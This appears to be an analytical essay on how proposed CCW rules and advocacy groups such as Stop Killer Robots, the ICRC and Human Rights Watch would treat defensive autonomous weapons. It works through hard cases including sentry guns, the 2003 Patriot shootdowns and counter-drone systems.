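Since 2024, a group of government experts under the CCW has been drafting possible elements of an agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, has no exemption for defensive weapons. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, including systems that only destroy objects. This describes Phalanx in automatic mode but probably not Iron Dome, if an operator has to order each launch. The draft leaves open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so states could still decide to exclude missile defenses.

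Several measures in the draft resemble the coalition's operational components. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and should restrict these weapons to military objects. Point-defense systems could meet most of these conditions fairly easily, though a cap on the number of engagements might be awkward during a saturation attack.

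The draft did not prohibit weapons that target people, and by August 2026 it had also lost its restriction on targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, objected to both omissions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wanted to confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These are much less likely to turn out to be civilian than, say, a bus that carries soldiers temporarily. Stop Killer Robots also wanted negotiators to add the ban on targeting people, but was willing to start from the text without it.

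The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair had already dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that the references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The coalition would not require constant direct control of Phalanx either, but it does want a new legal standard.

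Many states support a treaty. The group willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the coalition's research team. In autumn 2026 a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons won broader support, as the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states had backed such an instrument by the midpoint of the CCW's Review Conference in November.

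But the CCW works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with a pledge to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether they would be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots had wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty within one year, and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk.

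In its August briefing, the coalition had pointed to another route, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties, at least 65, call a negotiating conference without consensus. At the time, 66 parties were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, though not all of them had agreed to use Article 8. A treaty negotiated this way might not bind the United States and Israel, which make the best-known point-defense systems. Both opposed binding rules in November, even though the coalition had said since 2020 that a treaty would probably not restrict Phalanx or Iron Dome.

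## Hard cases: sentry guns, crewed aircraft and drone swarms

Phalanx and Iron Dome are easy cases for the coalition when they shoot at missiles, because they protect a ship or a town, nobody is inside the target, and people have set limits in advance on what the system can shoot at. Other defensive weapons fit only part of that description. The two organisations have written little about most of them, so a reader often has to infer their position from their general rules.

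### Sentry guns

South Korea's SGR-1 is a sentry robot for the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea. It carries a machine gun and finds people with heat and motion sensors. Israel's Sentry Tech is a chain of remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza border. Both are fixed and defensive, as Phalanx is. In 2012 Human Rights Watch treated them as precursors of fully autonomous weapons, because they could identify and target a threat but needed a person's permission to fire. The SGR-1 reportedly also has an automatic mode, in which it can fire without permission.

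Neither gun is an autonomous weapon under the coalition's definition while a soldier approves each shot. The coalition's note does not name the SGR-1, but its proposed ban would almost certainly apply in automatic mode, because the gun's target profile would be the heat and movement of a human body. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit such weapons "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control".

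A defensive purpose is therefore not enough to exempt a weapon. The coalition has also opposed narrowing the range of weapons under negotiation, for example in Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), a statement to the CCW experts. The experts took a similar view of purpose in September 2026, when their chair said that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to define these weapons by their purpose or primary function, according to a United Nations transcript.

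Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, favored a ban but came closer to an exemption for defense. Sauer thought it might be reasonable to exempt automatic systems "if their sole purpose is to protect human life by exclusively targeting incoming munitions". A sentry gun may also protect the lives of the soldiers behind it, so it fails only the requirement to target nothing but incoming munitions. Sauer placed automatic guns that target people at borders in a "gray area".

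The case for an automatic gun aimed at people is probably strongest in the demilitarised zone. Armies on both sides keep civilians out of most of it, and anyone crossing from the north at night may well be a soldier. A critic could extend Anderson and colleagues' argument about ships at sea to the zone, since civilians are unlikely to be in either place.

But the law also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not seriously risk violating those protections. North Korean soldiers have crossed the demilitarised zone to defect, and a heat and motion sensor would register much the same pattern for a defector as for an attacker. People near the Gaza border fence have included farmers and, in 2018, thousands of protesters. Human Rights Watch argued in 2025 that an autonomous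 weapon would struggle to distinguish peaceful protesters from violent ones, and that a person facing a machine might not know how to behave.

A soldier watching a screen can also misjudge these things, but usually has more time than a Phalanx crew. Someone running at 5 metres a second takes five minutes to cover 1.5 kilometres. Militaries use automatic fire against missiles mainly because a person would be too slow, a reason that hardly applies to an intruder on foot.

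Neither organisation has explained how its rules would treat a gun with both modes. Sauer pointed out that full autonomy may depend on a software switch, which makes it hard to tell whether a weapon is operating autonomously at a given time. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "designed or used" so that a person's presence triggers them. An army could therefore break the rule by developing the automatic mode, even if no soldier ever turned it on. The coalition's ban on development and production probably has the same effect. A country whose soldiers already approve every shot would lose little by removing the mode.

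### Crewed aircraft and vehicles

Phalanx can fire at aircraft and boats, and the American Patriot system launches guided missiles at both aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its July 2021 note, Stop Killer Robots acknowledged that vehicles may contain people and wrote that weapons targeting vehicles must remain under meaningful human control and comply with existing law. It added that the ban on targeting people would not necessarily apply to these weapons, because their target profiles are "not specifically designed to target people".

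This position is difficult to reconcile with part of the dignity argument. Human Rights Watch's 2025 report objects that a machine kills without understanding the value of a human life and that it reduces people to data points. The objection about data distinguishes a pilot from a soldier on foot, since the radar track represents the aircraft and contains nothing about the pilot, but the objection about understanding applies equally to both. If it is wrong for a machine to decide whether someone lives or dies, it is not obvious why it would be acceptable when that person is in a cockpit.

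The coalition could reply that forces attacking a warship or a tank have always aimed at the object, and that targeting individuals by their body heat is a different kind of act. This reply has some merit, but it does not fully answer the objection, because in both cases a person dies without anyone having decided on that particular attack.

The ICRC has a more practical reason for treating vehicles differently. Its proposal to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would still allow attacks on crewed tanks and warships, because they are unlikely to be civilian. This reasoning supports the coalition's distinction better than the dignity argument does.

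The ICRC's proposal would also close a loophole. Suppose an army programmed a weapon to attack motorcycles. The target profile would represent an object, but the attack would plainly be aimed at the rider. Under the 2021 note, the coalition could argue that the profile was really designed to target people, and the army could deny it. The ICRC's restriction would prohibit the weapon because motorcycles are not military by nature. Stop Killer Robots told the experts on 1 September 2026 that it regretted the removal of that restriction from their text, according to a United Nations transcript. So it seems to want more protection here than its own ban on targeting people provides.

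Some of the coalition's opponents also treat people and vehicles differently. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, thinks it is easier to show that a weapon can accurately identify enemy ships or planes than that it can judge whether a person is a combatant. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz 2025) describes a hypothetical uncrewed aircraft that finds and attacks enemy bombers under orders a commander gave beforehand. The coalition's ban on targeting people would not necessarily stop that aircraft either, although it is an attack weapon, so the rule about vehicles is not an exception for defense.

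#### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system's criteria covered many such missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also had poor communications with its headquarters, which might have given the crew more information about friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defense.

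The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

These findings are a problem for any exemption based only on the type of target. Sauer's exemption for systems that exclusively target munitions would have covered a Patriot battery used against munitions, but the system's criteria for a munition were broad enough to include a Tornado. A target profile protects aircrew only if it excludes their aircraft in practice.

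The Tornado case is also stronger evidence for the advocates than the Iran Air case that Human Rights Watch used in 2012. In Kuwait, the crew accepted the computer's wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew misread the situation even though their computer had the right data. A person did approve the launch in Kuwait, but better information and narrower criteria would probably have done more to save the Tornado than another approval. The coalition's proposed conditions address both information and criteria, since operators would have to understand what is in the area and what the weapon could attack.

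### Approval and veto

The Tornado case raises the question of how much control a quick approval gives a person, and whether Iron Dome's split-second approval gives any more than C-RAM's half-second veto.

If the operator is distracted, Iron Dome lets a rocket through because it needs approval to fire, while C-RAM, which fires unless vetoed, may shoot at something that isn't a rocket. A military might reasonably prefer a veto if missing a rocket is the greater danger and approval if firing by mistake is. But neither arrangement gives the operator time to investigate, so both do badly on Docherty's requirement of time to deliberate.

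Human Rights Watch has since become more demanding about speed. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks states to keep the speed and scale of military systems within "the cognitive capacities of users" and to ensure that life-and-death decisions do not become automated in practice. The briefing covers AI that helps people choose targets, and it explicitly excludes autonomous weapons. If applied to Iron Dome, however, its reasoning would suggest that a split-second approval is close to automation.

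In the same briefing, Human Rights Watch also offers the best defense of Iron Dome. It argues that an army cannot use time pressure it created itself as an excuse for skipping precautions. In missile defense, the attacker creates the pressure by launching the rocket, and the defenders cannot choose to slow down as an army can in its own bombing campaign.

Horowitz rejects the idea that a person must supervise each shot. An operator normally controls the Phalanx gun directly and switches it to automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can track and engage. Horowitz argues that humans exercise judgment when a commander authorises the gun's use and when the operator turns on automatic mode. Horowitz adds that the US government opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

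The disagreement over Phalanx is smaller than it sounds. Stop Killer Robots told the experts in September 2026 that control "does not mean constant direct control over systems". Like Horowitz, it can accept that a person exercises control by deciding when to turn on the automatic mode. But the coalition would also ask what the operator knew and how long the gun would stay on. The American delegation objected to making control a legal standard, not to considering such factors.

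### Fifty drones

Drones, which C-RAM and Mantis now defend against, make the problem of speed worse because they are cheap enough to be sent in large numbers. Neither organisation appears to have published a position on counter-drone weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) does not mention them. The papers from June to October 2026 listed on Stop Killer Robots' *Research and Resources* page include statements on human control and two regional briefings, but none mentions counter-drone defence in its title.

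In a hypothetical attack on a military base, fifty drones approach together at 50 metres a second. The base's radar detects them 3 kilometres away, 60 seconds before they arrive. If an operator needs 5 seconds to examine and approve each target, one operator can approve 12 in that time, which leaves 38. In practice, fewer than 12 approvals would come in time, because the defenders also need time to hit each drone after the operator approves the shot.

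Five operators could share the targets without automatic fire, provided they did not duplicate one another's work. Alternatively, a radar that detected the drones at 12.5 kilometres would give one operator the necessary 250 seconds. Ammunition is also a bottleneck. A full Phalanx magazine would provide only 31 rounds for each drone, so a single gun would probably run out before it had engaged them all.

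The operator could also approve the whole group at once, which would take perhaps 5 seconds and leave 55 for shooting. The CCW experts discussed excluding attacks in which people have determined a "specific group of targets". Their chair said this could mean a particular formation that personnel had identified, but not a general class of objects from which the system picks its own targets. On that reading, an operator who saw the fifty drones and ordered the system to destroy that formation might not be using an autonomous weapon.

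According to a United Nations transcript, Ireland worried that this exclusion would create a loophole, because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates. This concern is serious for a weapon that searches for hours, but much less so for an attack that is over in a minute, unless something else flies into the formation.

#### Automatic fire under the treaty's conditions

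Suppose the operator instead switches the base's guns to automatic mode for ten minutes. The guns fire at any small object that approaches the base at 30 to 80 metres a second. The coalition has not assessed such a system, but its conditions give a fairly clear result.

The targets are objects with nobody aboard, so the ban on targeting people does not apply. Whether the guns will hit only those targets is a harder question. A missile's speed distinguishes it from most civilian aircraft, but helicopters and light aeroplanes can also fly at 50 metres a second (180 kilometres an hour), so the guns would have to rely on size, altitude and direction as well. They could not easily distinguish an armed drone from a civilian one of the same size, so the operator would need some other reason to believe that no civilian drones were nearby.

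The area and duration are easy to limit. A circle with a radius of 3 kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres, and ten minutes is short enough for the operator's knowledge of local air traffic to remain useful. Falling drones and stray rounds are much less dangerous around a desert base than around an embassy in a city, so the same settings might be acceptable only at the base.

A limit on the number of engagements is more awkward. The chair proposed deleting it from the text, which already limited the scale of an operation. Turkey supported the deletion, arguing that nobody can sensibly fix the number in advance for operations involving several coordinated platforms. In its statement to the experts' final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the limit. A low limit would be dangerous against the swarm, because a gun that had to stop after 12 shots would let 38 drones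 through. But Stop Killer Robots objected only to an unlimited number. The operator could allow, say, 60 engagements and then have to authorise any more.

An operator could not veto fifty separate shots in a minute but could still stop all the guns if a helicopter appeared, which is a more realistic use of an override. Fixed rules about speed, size and direction support predictability by letting engineers test how the guns respond to a given radar track and letting the operator understand the result.

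The coalition would therefore probably allow this system in a sparsely populated area with little air traffic, even though no one approves each shot. This also weakens the claim that its treaty would leave armies defenceless against swarms. Militaries have themselves made only a limited case for autonomy based on speed. Sauer reported that in 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said the Pentagon would delegate authority to machines only for "things that go faster than human reaction time". Work's examples were cyber and electronic warfare, but the same reasoning applies to a drone swarm and not to most people on foot. Work added that competition with a less restrained rival might force the United States to reconsider.

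#### Machine-learned recognition

The result changes if the guns use a machine-learned classifier, a program trained on examples to tell drones from other objects. Such a classifier might well recognise a helicopter that the fixed rules would misclassify as a drone. Yet Docherty proposed prohibiting weapons that apply force based on machine learning. Read literally, this would ban the gun with the classifier and allow the one without it, even if the classifier made fewer errors.

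The coalition's current policy page does not list machine learning among its examples of prohibited weapons, but it does require users to understand how a weapon works. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch asked the experts to restore a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The concern, according to its June briefing, is that tests and simulations give only a partial picture of how an AI system might fail, and that engineers have trouble finding the source of an error when they cannot explain an output.

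One possible compromise is to use the classifier only to block shots. The fixed rules would still have to identify an object as a target, and the classifier could then prevent the shot if the object looked like a helicopter. The classifier's mistakes could let a drone through but could not add a new kind of target. Neither organisation has proposed this, though it seems consistent with the reasons they give. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit a classifier that kept learning during the attack and began to accept new kinds of target.

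#### Roaming interceptors

Some defenders might prefer to hunt the attackers with their own drones. An interceptor that flies at 60 metres a second for ten minutes can end up 36 kilometres away. Its operator may know what is in the air over the base but nothing about the town where the chase ends. The interceptor is still defensive and aimed at objects, but it no longer operates in the small, familiar area that made Phalanx acceptable.

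The coalition would ban the interceptor if nobody could limit where or for how long it operated. If its software kept it within 3 kilometres of the base and ended its mission after ten minutes, it would probably be legal under the same kinds of conditions as the guns. Human Rights Watch grouped loitering munitions with Phalanx in 2025, which supports this reading.

Jamming makes those limits more important, because an operator who has lost contact with an interceptor cannot call it back. Turkey told the experts that systems need enough autonomy to defend themselves and complete their missions when communications fail. The coalition's rules seem to allow that as long as the interceptor stays within the area, time and target type that a person set before launch. They would not allow the interceptor to widen its search on its own to follow a drone that had crossed the boundary.
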